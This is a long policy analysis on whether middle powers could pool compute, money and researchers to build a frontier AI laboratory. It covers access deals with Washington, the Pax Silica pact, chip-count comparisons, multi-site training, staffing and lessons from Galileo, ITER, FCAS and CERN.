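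Forethought's deeper worry is that the United States could stop needing allies once it had superintelligence. Its proposed remedies are extreme. Allies might obtain the means to destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access, or persuade Washington to build a superintelligence that refuses to help subjugate other countries. Forethought concedes that checking whether it would refuse would be more like predicting who would win a civil war than inspecting a machine. For anyone who takes superintelligence seriously, these ideas show how much a promise of access alone leaves unsolved.

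### A vote in the leader's project

Four months earlier, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) had outlined a much closer relationship. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The proposal takes its structure from Intelsat, the American-led organisation through which countries jointly ran communications satellites from the 1960s.

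There would be nine founding members. Five are the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four are Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which make essential parts of the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join later. France is not on the list either. Votes would follow shares in the project:

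| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Reserved for all countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other countries and companies (companies get no vote) | 23% |

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into a model, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need the support of at least five of its eight partners. Any four partners could block a major decision, but even all eight together could not overrule the United States.

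Other provisions would protect the allies if the United States tried to take over. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all founding members would hold kill switches for every site. If the technology allowed, each founder would keep a part of the encrypted model, and decrypting the whole would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

This would be cheaper for the allies than a laboratory of their own. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the founders paid for a project of that size in proportion to their shares, the eight allies would together owe $150 billion, less than a third of Leicht's estimate for the moonshot. In return, they would agree to ban all frontier training outside the project, so a participating country could not keep an independent frontier laboratory as insurance.

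Washington might not agree. The proposal offers it shared costs, foreign talent, a secure supply of chips and lasting dominance, but it already has most of these. It would also lose the freedom to decide on deployment alone, which it used in June 2026. Forethought lists threats that might change its mind, including an "Airbus for AGI". The case for joining the leader therefore overlaps with the case for pooling, because the allies would get better terms if they could plausibly build an alternative themselves. Forethought also thinks they should form a coalition before approaching Washington. It presents the plan as work in progress and expects most of the details to be wrong.

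### Which strategy suits which future

How good any of this advice is depends on how AI develops. In October 2026, Winter-Levy and two co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment sorted the possibilities by the speed of frontier progress and the size of the frontier premium:

| | Large premium | Small premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | Chokepoint World | Transform or Die |
| **Slow progress** | Tiered Access | Adopt for Advantage |

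In Chokepoint World, compute brings dramatic gains and the leading companies learn to stop others from distilling their models, so the American lead grows. Models acquire cyber and military abilities far beyond those of Mythos, and security agencies sharply restrict access to them. Allied governments may win some special access for their agencies, but the public gets much less. For some middle powers, the best strategy is to hold a position in the supply chain, or some other form of interdependence, that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off.

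If the premium were large but progress slower, a country would do best to secure a place in the highest tier of customers, so alignment and Forethought's bargain would both be valuable. Leicht and Ball's argument is strongest if the premium is small, because good models would then be cheap and widely available. Countries whose firms and ministries reorganise slowly would lose out if progress were fast, but slower progress would give them time to adapt, and whoever used the models well would benefit.

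Winter-Levy lists pooling resources for frontier models and hardware among the strategies that people advocate, along with sovereign models, chokepoints, faster adoption and bets on new kinds of technology. Pooling is not the winning strategy in any one world, but the matrix helps show where it would be useful. A joint laboratory would be most valuable in Chokepoint World, but it would also be hardest to build there because the leaders are pulling away. It probably has the best chance in Tiered Access, where the potential gain is still large but the frontier moves more slowly. There is little reason to pay for a joint laboratory if the premium is small.

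Governments have to choose before they know which world they are in, and that world may change. The Carnegie article therefore looks for strategies that work in several worlds, and finds chokepoints valuable in almost all of them. It also warns against waiting for certainty, and cites Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as a large bet that paid off. Taiwan succeeded by making chips for the industry's leaders, which is closer to specialisation than to a rival project, though advocates of a joint laboratory could also cite it because Taiwan entered an industry that others led.

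### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the American-led pact on AI supply chains, is the closest thing to organised alignment. The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea founded it in December 2025. Its declaration, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published with the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), covers areas from minerals and energy to chips and frontier models. Signatories intend to coordinate against dumping and other unfair trade practices, screen investments more carefully and cooperate to protect sensitive technology. They also "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration specifies no sums of money, deadlines or penalties.

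Members of Pax Silica have received little so far. In *AI security*, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, told IANS (2026) about a $50 million logistics platform for Panama, a manufacturing curriculum developed with Stanford University and an industrial zone in the Philippines. The State Department also intends to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, a sympathetic assessment from August, Bean found few tangible results beyond such projects and described the pact as a hub with spokes, in which the United States draws on each partner's strengths. Members mostly gain a closer link to Washington, rather than something they hold in common, as they would in a pool.

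The pact has still grown quickly. Helberg counted 24 members in late June 2026, and ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counted 25 by August. Bean counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Canada is not a member. A separate statement on AI has 35 signatories, who promise to favor growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

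On 27 March, EU member states failed to give the European Commission a mandate to negotiate entry to Pax Silica because France would have voted against it. Paulic, in *Semiconductors*, reported that France feared the pact would mainly serve American economic interests and leave the United States in charge. France saw the pact as an attempt to colonise Europe, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*, though it denied having held up the mandate alone. Greece, Finland and Sweden had meanwhile signed individually. The Commission wanted the EU to join as a bloc and offered member states guarantees about the pact's governance and their role in it. Member states approved entry on 3 June without discussion, as Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026) reported.

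Nine days later Washington ordered the cut-off. The Commission still signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June, while European customers were waiting for Fable 5 to return. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) lists secure chip supplies and new opportunities for European business as the reasons. Signing was reasonable on those grounds, since Europe cannot make the chips it needs, but it did not guarantee access to models.

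It also did not bring the EU into every part of the initiative. On 15 November, the seven founders and three newer members (India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates) signed a further declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive AI technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists no EU state among the signatories.

Membership in Pax Silica could also limit a country's freedom to pool. In August, Reuters obtained a draft American letter to the 35 signatories of the AI statement. The draft describes Pax Silica as a commitment that members cannot combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own" (Taipei Times, 2026). The likely target was a rival organisation that China had launched in July, which Kazakhstan had also joined. But the draft does not name China, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*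 (2026) notes that the wording is broad enough to cover independent projects among allies. It is unclear whether Washington ever sent the letter. If it adopted that position, Germany or the Netherlands could have to choose between good standing in Pax Silica and a serious joint laboratory.

### Whether access can be made hard to revoke

The main objection to all these strategies is that the United States can withdraw any access it grants. The June order affected close allies and paying customers, and nothing in the Pax Silica declaration would prevent another such order. Those who favour negotiating access have three main replies.

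Supporters of negotiating access rely most on mutual dependence. Leicht's *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* advises each country to find a sector that AI advances need in order to have real-world effects. If an American model designs a new medicine, somebody still has to test and manufacture it, and European, Japanese and South Korean firms are good at such work. Cutting those countries off would then delay the benefits that American companies have promised their investors. This should discourage a calculated cut-off, but it offers less protection against an order like the one in June, if Leicht is right that officials issued it without seriously considering the allies. An ally would also lose a model within hours, whereas the United States might not feel the loss of a foreign factory for months and could use that time to build its own.

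The second reply is to get the promise in writing, but its supporters disagree about who should sign it. Chatham House recommends agreements between governments. In his June interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht called deals with Washington too volatile because an unrelated dispute could wreck them. He would have countries sign with American companies instead. A country would build data centres quickly, offer the capacity to American developers and demand in return that any model sold in the United States also be sold in that country. If the US government then tried to cut the country off, Nvidia and Anthropic would lobby to protect their investments.

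However, a contract cannot override an export order, and Anthropic complied with one immediately in June. Corporate lobbying may therefore shorten a cut-off but not prevent it. A good contract could at least settle how long older models stay available and who regains access first. It would also require concessions, and Caffarra complains that Europe would be begging for access while giving American cloud companies permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks to build there.

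The third reply is to run the models locally, but the data centre's location matters less than who controls the software in it. Under the June order, an American company running Fable 5 in Sweden would still have had to refuse Swedish users. Local hosting gives real security only if the host has a complete copy of the model that it can run without the developer's permission. American developers would be reluctant to hand over that copy, which is their most valuable secret, and Washington would probably treat the transfer as an export too. The practical substitute is to keep an open-weight model in reserve, which Brookings also recommends.

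Leicht said in the same interview that a country is fully protected only if it has its own frontier model. He described every other strategy, including these measures, as a bet that Washington will remain reasonable, that cheap models will stay good enough, or that enough of the profit will go to the countries that use AI. He thinks a country that makes several of these bets will probably be fine.

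## Could pooled compute and talent reach the frontier?

EFAI is cheap because it is small. A pool meant to compete with even one American developer would need several hundred times as much compute. The schemes are hard to compare as published because some supporters measure them in GPU hours and others in chips, gigawatts or dollars.

### Every scheme on one scale

The 100 million GPU hours a year that the Élysée announced for EFAI equal about 11,400 chips running continuously. OpenEuroLLM (2025), an EU project to train open language models, received about a tenth as much in December 2025, spread over four public supercomputers. Abecassis and colleagues were counting on five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each. Leicht wants about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips.

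These chips differ in power, so a simple count can be misleading. In the arithmetic that makes up most of training, a Blackwell chip does the work of roughly two and a half H100s, while an A100, from the generation before the H100, does about a third as much as an H100. The journalist 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, using Epoch AI's customs data, that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only 10 per cent of the compute. The average chip there is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

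The conversions below assume Blackwell chips for the gigafactories and for Leicht's project, and something close to an H100 for the existing European machines.

| Scheme or site | Published size | H100 equivalents | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM | 10 million GPU hours | 1,100, if used over one year | Granted in December 2025 |
| EFAI | 100 million GPU hours a year | 11,400 | Five years from 2027 |
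| Jupiter, a German public supercomputer | 24,000 chips | 24,000 | Operating |
| One gigafactory | 100,000 chips | 250,000 | Planned for mid-2028 |
| Five gigafactories | 500,000 chips | 1.25 million | 2027 in the Blueprint |
| Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee | 946 megawatts | 1.4 million | Operating |
| Seven gigafactories | 700,000 chips | 1.75 million | Planned for mid-2028 |
| Leicht's project | 3 million chips | 7.5 million | Over four years |

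EFAI's figure could be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction, depending on which machines its members lend. This hardly matters, because Colossus 2 could deliver EFAI's yearly allowance in three days. The 1.4 million comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By November 2026 Colossus 2 was no longer the largest site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks it second, behind New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic and can draw 1,037 megawatts. OpenAI's site at Abilene is third, with 824 megawatts.

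The gigafactories compare better with ordinary large sites. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, counted more than 60 very large AI data centres, built or under construction, with a total of about 12 million H100 equivalents. The average is 200,000 or a little less, so one gigafactory would be slightly above average. But it would come a few years after the world's largest site reached a similar size. Epoch AI puts the largest site at 200,000 H100 equivalents in February 2025 and 300,000 that June.

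Only Leicht's project is on the scale of a leading developer, because he based its size on what one American laboratory had already scheduled. Its 5 to 6 gigawatts would be roughly a quarter of the 20.4 gigawatts that Epoch AI estimates for the 99 AI data centres it tracks. (Calculating from power instead of chip count gives 5 to 7.5 million H100 equivalents, so the table shows the high end.) Finding the electricity would be difficult but conceivable. Europe 2031 projects that Europe will have 21 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2031 under present policy, about four times what Leicht's project needs. Leicht points out that Germany built gas import terminals within ten months in 2022, despite its reputation for slow construction.

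However, the compute at the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, one American site will have as much compute as Leicht's entire project in about a year and a half, well before the four-year build ends. Leicht expected the American laboratories to add to their plans, but it is doubtful that $500 billion would still buy parity when the build is finished.

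### How the forecasts of 2025 have held up

Colossus 2 now has about as much compute as the Blueprint counted in the G7 and China combined in late 2025. That count covered only known clusters, and newer estimates of the world total are far higher. Liang's 12 million made up about 27 per cent of the world's deployed compute, which implies a total of 44 million by July 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a total of 17.1 million, growing 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the total would grow from 17.1 million to 44 million in nine or ten months, so the two estimates are compatible.

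The national shares were more durable than the totals, but they are shifting to a pool's disadvantage. According to 何, the United States obtained 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, compared with 72 per cent since 2022. That left 22 per cent for all other countries, including China and the Gulf states.

Costs have also exceeded the memo's projections. If Colossus 2 consists of Blackwell chips, it has about 560,000 of them, which would cost more than $50 billion at Leicht's prices. Those prices are high because the project would be new to building. But even at half those prices, Colossus 2, a site operating in 2026, would cost more than the $20.6 billion the memo expected the leader to pay in 2028.

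The European chips, meanwhile, are late. Abecassis and colleagues expected five gigafactories to deliver by 2027, a date that the EU will now miss.

None of this quite refutes their claim that pooled machines could produce a frontier model within a few years. Before Colossus 2 was finished, Epoch AI expected that the largest training run two years later might use about 2.5 million H100 equivalents. Seven gigafactories would have 70 per cent of that. But the claim depends on all seven opening on time and working on one model, even though private consortia will be running them for paying customers. The claim is also only about producing a single model. If the trend of the past two years continues, the largest American site would have about 9 million H100 equivalents by mid-2028, five times as many as all the gigafactories together, and its owner would use most of them for the experiments that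 lead to the next model.

### Training one model at several sites

Even if the members agreed to work on one model, their chips would still be in different countries, and the usual way of training is designed for chips in one building.

To train a model across several sites, engineers give each site a full copy of the model and a different part of the data. Each site calculates how the parameters should change to fit its data better. The sites then exchange these changes, average them, update all the copies and start the next step. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, one set of changes is 2 terabytes. Sending that over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes 160 seconds. If the calculation takes ten seconds, the chips are idle for 94 per cent of the time.

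The delay comes from the amount of data rather than the distance, since a signal crosses Europe in a few hundredths of a second. The first of two ways to deal with this is to buy much faster links. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres in 2023, exchanging updates at every step over its own network. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had connected sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart, for the same purpose.

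The other is to exchange less often. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains alone for hundreds of steps before the sites compare results. In small tests with eight groups of chips, it matched ordinary training while sending 500 times less data. On the 100-gigabit link above, a 160-second exchange after every 500 steps would waste only about 3 per cent of the time.

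The start-up Prime Intellect tried a version of this in 2024 with INTELLECT-1, a model of 10 billion parameters, using up to 112 H100s on three continents. The chips were computing between 83 and 96 per cent of the time, with the lowest figure when machines on all three continents took part. The model was tiny by frontier standards, and besides the time lost to waiting, copies that train apart for too long can learn slightly less from the same data. Still, a pool with good links would probably lose only a tenth or a fifth of its compute, which is a much smaller problem than having a sixth of a leader's chips.

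Changes in how developers use compute also favour scattered sites. In reinforcement learning, data centres can generate a model's attempts at a problem independently and need an updated copy of the model only occasionally. Most research experiments are small enough to run at a single site.

Europe's public machines face more mundane obstacles. They contain different makes and generations of chips, so a slow site can hold up a fast one, and engineers have to write and test software for each. They also have other users. OpenEuroLLM was the first AI project to get strategic access to several EuroHPC centres at once, but getting time on four machines is different from running them together. Gintautas Vindašius writes in *Federated Coordination for European AI Infrastructure* that some projects run short of compute while machines elsewhere in Europe are underused. He proposes a body that would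 send jobs to whichever centre has room. That would help hundreds of medium-sized users, but a single large training run needs several governments to clear their machines for the same months, which they could decide to do at any time but so far have not.

### Whether the researchers would come

Abecassis and colleagues base their optimism about staffing on the 87 highly cited researchers with some tie to a country outside the United States and China. Such a tie won't necessarily persuade anyone to change jobs, and the count includes even a Chinese researcher at an American company's London office. Citations also favour people who published influential papers years ago, while much of the knowledge a new laboratory needs is held by younger engineers whose employers do not let them publish.

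Some researchers do come back, and others never left. Mistral's founders had worked for Google DeepMind and Meta in Europe. Yann LeCun, a leading French computer scientist, left Meta at the end of 2025 and started a company, AMI Labs, in Paris. Many people at American laboratories already live in London, Paris, Zurich or Toronto, so a pool could hire them without asking them to move. But LeCun left to pursue an alternative to language models, and Mistral's founders wanted their own company. Neither case shows that thousands of engineers would join a government-owned project to repeat what their current employers do.

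The pay would have to be high. Leicht budgets $5 million to $8 million a year for each senior researcher. At that rate, EFAI's €160 million a year of private money would cover about 20 to 35 of them, with nothing left for other staff. Some researchers would accept less for the freedom to publish, but the pay cut would be large.

Meta's experience suggests that money alone is not enough to reach the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues say the company had plentiful chips and data but struggled to get there, partly because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers. Meta then offered some of the highest salaries ever paid to scientists, but in June 2026 Leicht still described its new laboratory as troubled by internal quarrels. xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, had built some of the largest data centres in the world and was renting one to Anthropic. If companies with this much compute can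 fall behind even though they don't need partners' agreement, a coalition of governments could too. Leicht accepts this, so he would begin by recruiting a few respected leaders in the hope that others would follow.

Another reason Leicht gives for hiring from the leaders is that new employees bring their old employers' methods with them, which he describes as a more or less legal kind of industrial espionage. American laboratories keep up with one another this way, and it would save a new laboratory years of work. He expects the opportunity to shrink, because laboratories are dividing their secrets among smaller groups and AI agents are doing more of the work that colleagues used to explain to each other. If he is right, a pool that starts in 2029 will learn less from each hire than one that starts now.

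### How far behind a smaller budget leaves a developer

Matching what a leader did last year keeps getting cheaper. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model that has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several benchmarks because its makers chose and cleaned their data carefully. That result may not hold on other benchmarks. Both examples show that a follower can spend less than the leader did, though they concern the cost of using a model more than the cost of developing one.

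But the leaders benefit from better methods too, and apply them to more chips. As a rough calculation, suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, which is close to an estimate Epoch AI's researchers published in 2024, and that a leader triples its compute each year, slightly less than the growth of the largest sites. The leader's effective compute then grows ninefold a year. A pool with a ninth of the leader's compute would be one year behind, and a pool with one eighty-first would be two years behind.

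That lag stays constant only if the pool also triples its compute every year. EFAI's allowance is flat for five years. If it tried to build language models like the leaders', it would start more than two years behind a developer with a site the size of Colossus 2, and fall another six months behind each year. Seven gigafactories working on one model in 2028 would be less than a year behind a developer whose only site was the largest one.

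By this reasoning, Chinese developers should be about eleven months behind, because China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States. But the Blueprint's general lag for open models, the best of which are Chinese, is only a little over six months. Chinese developers do better than their compute alone would predict, presumably because they can study the leaders' products, train on those products' answers and read published research. A pool could do the same for as long as the leaders' models remain on sale.

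The absolute numbers are encouraging as well. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. All of China's developers together therefore had about 2 million, and Leicht's project would have almost four times that. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in late 2024 took 2.8 million GPU hours. EFAI's allowance for a single year would cover 35 such runs, though not the experiments that preceded them. A mid-sized pool could clearly train a decent model somewhat behind the frontier.

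Being somewhat behind the frontier has not paid well, though. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI. A middle-power project that trailed the frontier would also have to compete with free Chinese models.

### If AI speeds up AI research

The calculation above assumes that everyone's methods improve at the same rate. That assumption is getting harder to defend, because the leaders now use their own models for much of their research.

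METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If a pool kept to the old pace while a leader moved twice as fast, the pool would fall another year behind every year, measured in progress at the old pace. A pool that started one year behind would be three years behind after two years.

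This is the best evidence that the gap will grow, but it covers only one company and tasks with clear instructions, while research also involves deciding what to try. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. Followers can also get part of the same acceleration by buying coding agents or downloading open ones.

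The size of that part depends on what the leaders will sell. Leicht thinks other developers could copy Anthropic's limits on using its best models for frontier work. He hopes OpenAI might sell the project a large contract, if only to look more generous than Anthropic, or that the project could run the agents on its own chips in return for access. Either arrangement would depend on a competitor's goodwill. If the project had only year-old agents, 3,000 well-paid engineers would get no more done than a smaller team with the latest ones.

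A shortage of chips could slow the leaders. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have been increasing their compute faster than the world has, partly by taking a larger share of what exists. Within a few years they may hold so much of it that they can grow only as fast as factories make chips. Josh You of Epoch AI found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a slower rate than in 2023. If the leaders grew more slowly, a pool could keep its share more cheaply, but the shortage would also make chips harder for the pool to buy.

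### Betting on a different method

EFAI is looking for a better approach instead of copying the leaders, which is appealing given these numbers. Leicht is probably right that such efforts are unlikely to succeed, but the bigger difficulty is what happens if one does.

Ideas in AI spread quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek published a comparable one with its full training method in January 2025. This speed helps followers, who waited only four months in this case, but it hurts a small laboratory that finds something first and publishes it, because an American developer could test the idea at a hundred times the scale within weeks.

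A pool that takes this route therefore needs a way to scale up fast. Three months on one gigafactory would give it twice EFAI's yearly allowance. Governments could write an option for such access into the contracts they are about to sign with the gigafactories' operators, and the option would cost little if nobody used it.

Pooling looks more promising where members have something that money cannot quickly buy. European and Japanese manufacturers have factory data that developers cannot collect from the internet, and they could share it with the pool's laboratory first. That advantage would last longer than a clever algorithm. It might produce the best industrial robots in the world, but not the kind of frontier model that worries defence ministries.

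### How to tell whether a pool is catching up

The pool's progress is better measured by how many months its models lag behind the leaders' than by benchmark scores, since the leaders will have moved on by the time a score is published. For each new model, an independent evaluator could find the date on which a leader first released one equally good, using tasks that neither developer had seen. If the pool's first model were fourteen months behind, its second ten and its third seven, the gap would be closing. If the lag held steady at ten months, the pool would be a fast follower. One good result could come from luck or distillation, so convincing evidence would require the lag to shrink at least twice in a row, including on long tasks such as writing software or defending a network. The true gap would still be somewhat larger than the measured one, because leaders keep stronger models in-house.

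The pool's model would also have to beat the best open-weight model that its members could have downloaded for free. This is a lower standard than the frontier, but no public model from the middle powers has met it so far.

China's progress will provide some evidence before any pool has a model to test. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028. If Chinese developers are still only months behind in 2028, a pool with far fewer chips than the leaders has a fair chance of doing the same. If they are two years behind, even Leicht's budget would probably be too small.

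The laboratory's own engineers would provide an earlier sign that is easier to obtain. They will know the American coding agents well, so when they start to prefer the laboratory's own agents for everyday work, without being told to, the pool will be close to the frontier.

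## Would the members stay together?

Catching up with the leaders would take years of steady spending. In any of those years, a partner could have a new government, a budget crisis or a better offer from Washington. Some earlier agreements to share expensive technology have lasted for decades, while others collapsed before they produced anything.

### What a member gains by leaving

Suppose ten countries plan a laboratory that costs €100 billion. Allowing for the chance of failure, its models are worth €15 billion to each country that gets them. Each country pays €10 billion and expects to gain €5 billion overall. But if the laboratory publishes its models, a country can leave, save its €10 billion and download them anyway. The pool can prevent this by giving its models only to members that pay.

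Outside offers could still break up the group. A member that leaves gives up an expected gain of €5 billion, so a slightly larger American offer would be enough to tempt it away. The other nine would then owe €11.1 billion each and gain only €3.9 billion, which makes the next member cheaper to win over. Four such offers, costing about €12 billion in total, would end the €100 billion project, because the remaining six members would each owe €16.7 billion for something worth €15 billion.

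Real governments also care about their reputations and about one another, so they would probably not leave over a small difference. But American officials clearly have a reason to try to draw them away. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo drawing on a workshop held five days after the Fable order, considers a "third stack", a set of AI technology independent of both the United States and China. It expects serious collective action problems and warns that Washington could see such an effort as a security challenge and use bilateral deals to thwart it.

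Members can also do a lot of damage without leaving, by disagreeing about the project's purpose, holding up its budget or insisting on work for their own firms.

### Competing members and an unclear purpose: Gaia-X

The German and French economics ministers presented Gaia-X in June 2020 as Europe's answer to the American cloud companies. It had 22 founding members, half of them German and half French. Some expected it to produce a European cloud provider, while others wanted common rules that would let customers move their data between existing providers. Gaia-X settled on the rules. It soon had more than 300 members, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba and Huawei, so the companies Europe wanted to depend on less were helping to write its standards. The French cloud company Scaleway, a founding member, left in November 2021.

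European providers' share of their home cloud market fell from 27 per cent in 2017 to about 13 per cent in 2022, according to the market analysts Synergy Research Group. Gaia-X did not cause the decline but did nothing visible to stop it. Brookings blames Gaia-X's diffuse governance and lack of capital, and points out that no single party was responsible for a product.

A joint frontier laboratory would at least have a product. EFAI falls somewhere between such a laboratory and a project with no product, since it will have computers and researchers but also several aims that could easily compete for the same money.

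### Budget disputes and delay: Galileo

Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, had a clear purpose from the start. But the American GPS was already free, so finance ministers could always ask why they should pay for another system. Ministers could ask the same about a joint AI laboratory, since open-weight models are already free to download.

The EU planned to have Galileo working by 2008 for a little over €3 billion, with private companies paying two-thirds of the cost of putting the satellites into service. Members of the European Space Agency first spent about a year arguing over their shares of the development work. The companies interested in running the system then merged into one consortium, leaving the EU with nobody else to negotiate with. In 2005 a political deal promised five countries headquarters or control centres, but the companies still would not accept the commercial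 risk, and the talks collapsed in 2007.

The EU then decided to pay for everything itself. It set aside €3.4 billion for 2007 to 2013, partly from unspent farm subsidies, and about €7 billion for the following seven years. Both amounts also covered a smaller companion system. Spain held out for its own ground centre until the end of the negotiations. Galileo's first services began in December 2016, eight years late.

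Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, now works well, and billions of phones use it. The rescue of the project succeeded largely because the money came from the EU's common budget, which governments fix for seven years at a time, so no single treasury could stop paying halfway through. But an eight-year delay would be much harder to survive in AI than in satellite navigation, and a pool that included Canada or Japan could not rely on the EU budget for their shares.

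### Work shared out by nationality: ITER

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has seven members: the EU, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. According to NEI Magazine, Europe bears 45.6 per cent of the construction cost and the others 9.1 per cent each, mainly by supplying components, systems and buildings instead of cash. Each government can therefore spend most of its contribution at home. Each also wants its own industry to learn the most advanced techniques, so six of the seven members made superconductor for the same set of magnets.

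The central organisation has to fit all these parts together without directly controlling the firms that make them. According to Physics Today's *US taking a hard look at its involvement in ITER* (2014), even key technical posts were reserved for particular nationalities. An outside review in 2013 urged ITER to hire the best-qualified people instead. In the year to August 2013, ITER met 92 per cent of its milestones for the most critical components but only 52 per cent overall.

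Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* reported the review's warning that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". The review's eleven recommendations included replacing the director general and cutting the number of senior managers by at least half. A new director general took over in 2015, and FuseNet's *ITER council confirms new first plasma date* reports that the project then met its milestones on time for a while. But his schedule needed another €4 billion and set the reactor's first operation for December 2025, a date ITER also missed. The original estimate for the whole reactor was €5 billion. IFPiLM's *ITER's new project baseline* reports that the current plan adds a further €5 billion and postpones operation with real fusion fuel by four years, to 2039.

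National shares did not cause all of this. Nobody had built such a machine before, and French regulators had to approve it. The US administration also made matters worse by limiting its payments to $225 million a year. The head of the American project office estimated that removing the limit could save up to $500 million. The American Institute of Physics cites official estimates in which the cost of the American contribution rose from $1.122 billion, with completion by 2013, to $3.915 billion, with completion by 2032. A member can therefore formally keep its commitment and still delay the whole project by paying slowly.

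Yet ITER has held together well. The United States left in 1999 but came back in 2003, and Russia is still a member despite its war in Ukraine. According to ITER (2025, 2026), the project was slightly ahead of its revised schedule in late 2025, and the seven members again promised to work together in June 2026. The national shares that slow the work probably also help keep the members together, because a government that left would be cancelling contracts with its own companies.

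### Partners who want different things: FCAS

The most recent warning is the collapse of the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), which involved two of EFAI's founders. Emmanuel Macron and Angela Merkel launched the €100 billion project in 2017 to develop a fighter aircraft, drones and a secure data network, and Spain joined later. In June 2026, after months of deadlock, France and Germany gave up on the fighter. *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026) reported the decision four days before Anthropic received its export order.

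France, Germany and Spain fell out over their joint fighter programme, FCAS, without an American offer to divide them. Dassault, representing France, and Airbus, representing Germany and Spain, disagreed about specifications and control. The governments also needed different aircraft. France wanted one that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, but the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said his country needed neither capability. *After FCAS* (2026), a policy brief from the Brussels research centre CSDS, reports that Dassault now seems likely to lead a French project, while Airbus has proposed a largely German one. Germany might also join the fighter programme run by Britain, Japan and Italy.

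AI models are easier to share in this respect because each country can adapt a copy for its own purposes. But members could still quarrel over whether to publish the model or let armed forces use it. They would have to make a single decision about publication for the whole laboratory, and would do better to make it before buying chips.

### Why CERN lasted

CERN began in 1954 with twelve member states and has outlasted most of the governments' other joint ventures. Members pay into one budget, mainly in cash and according to their national income. They fund shared machines near Geneva instead of each building part of a machine at home. Each state has one vote on the governing council, and most decisions need only a majority, so one finance ministry usually cannot block a project. Companies compete for contracts, although CERN makes some allowance for countries that have received too little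 work.

CERN has also survived members leaving or hesitating. Yugoslavia left in 1961, and Spain left in 1969 and returned in 1983. Britain declined to join its large new accelerator in 1968, then changed its mind two years later. In 2009 Austria's science minister announced that the country would leave, but the chancellor overruled him within two weeks after physicists protested. No member was indispensable, and each had scientists at home who would lose something specific if it left.

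CERN has had easier conditions than an AI pool would. Its machines do not become obsolete in two years, and its annual budget of well over a billion Swiss francs, split among more than twenty states, is small enough that ministers seldom fight over it. The United States also encouraged its creation. The American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed a European laboratory at a UNESCO meeting in 1950, and Washington never had a reason to pay members to leave. CERN is therefore good evidence about voting and budgets, but weak evidence about whether members would resist a hostile outsider.

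### What Washington could offer

Leicht imagines the United States offering one close ally huge data centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. The offer would be cheap for Washington, since private companies would pay for the data centres and the exemption would require no spending. A country that had joined the pool because it feared another cut-off would then value the pool's model less, once the United States had promised it access.

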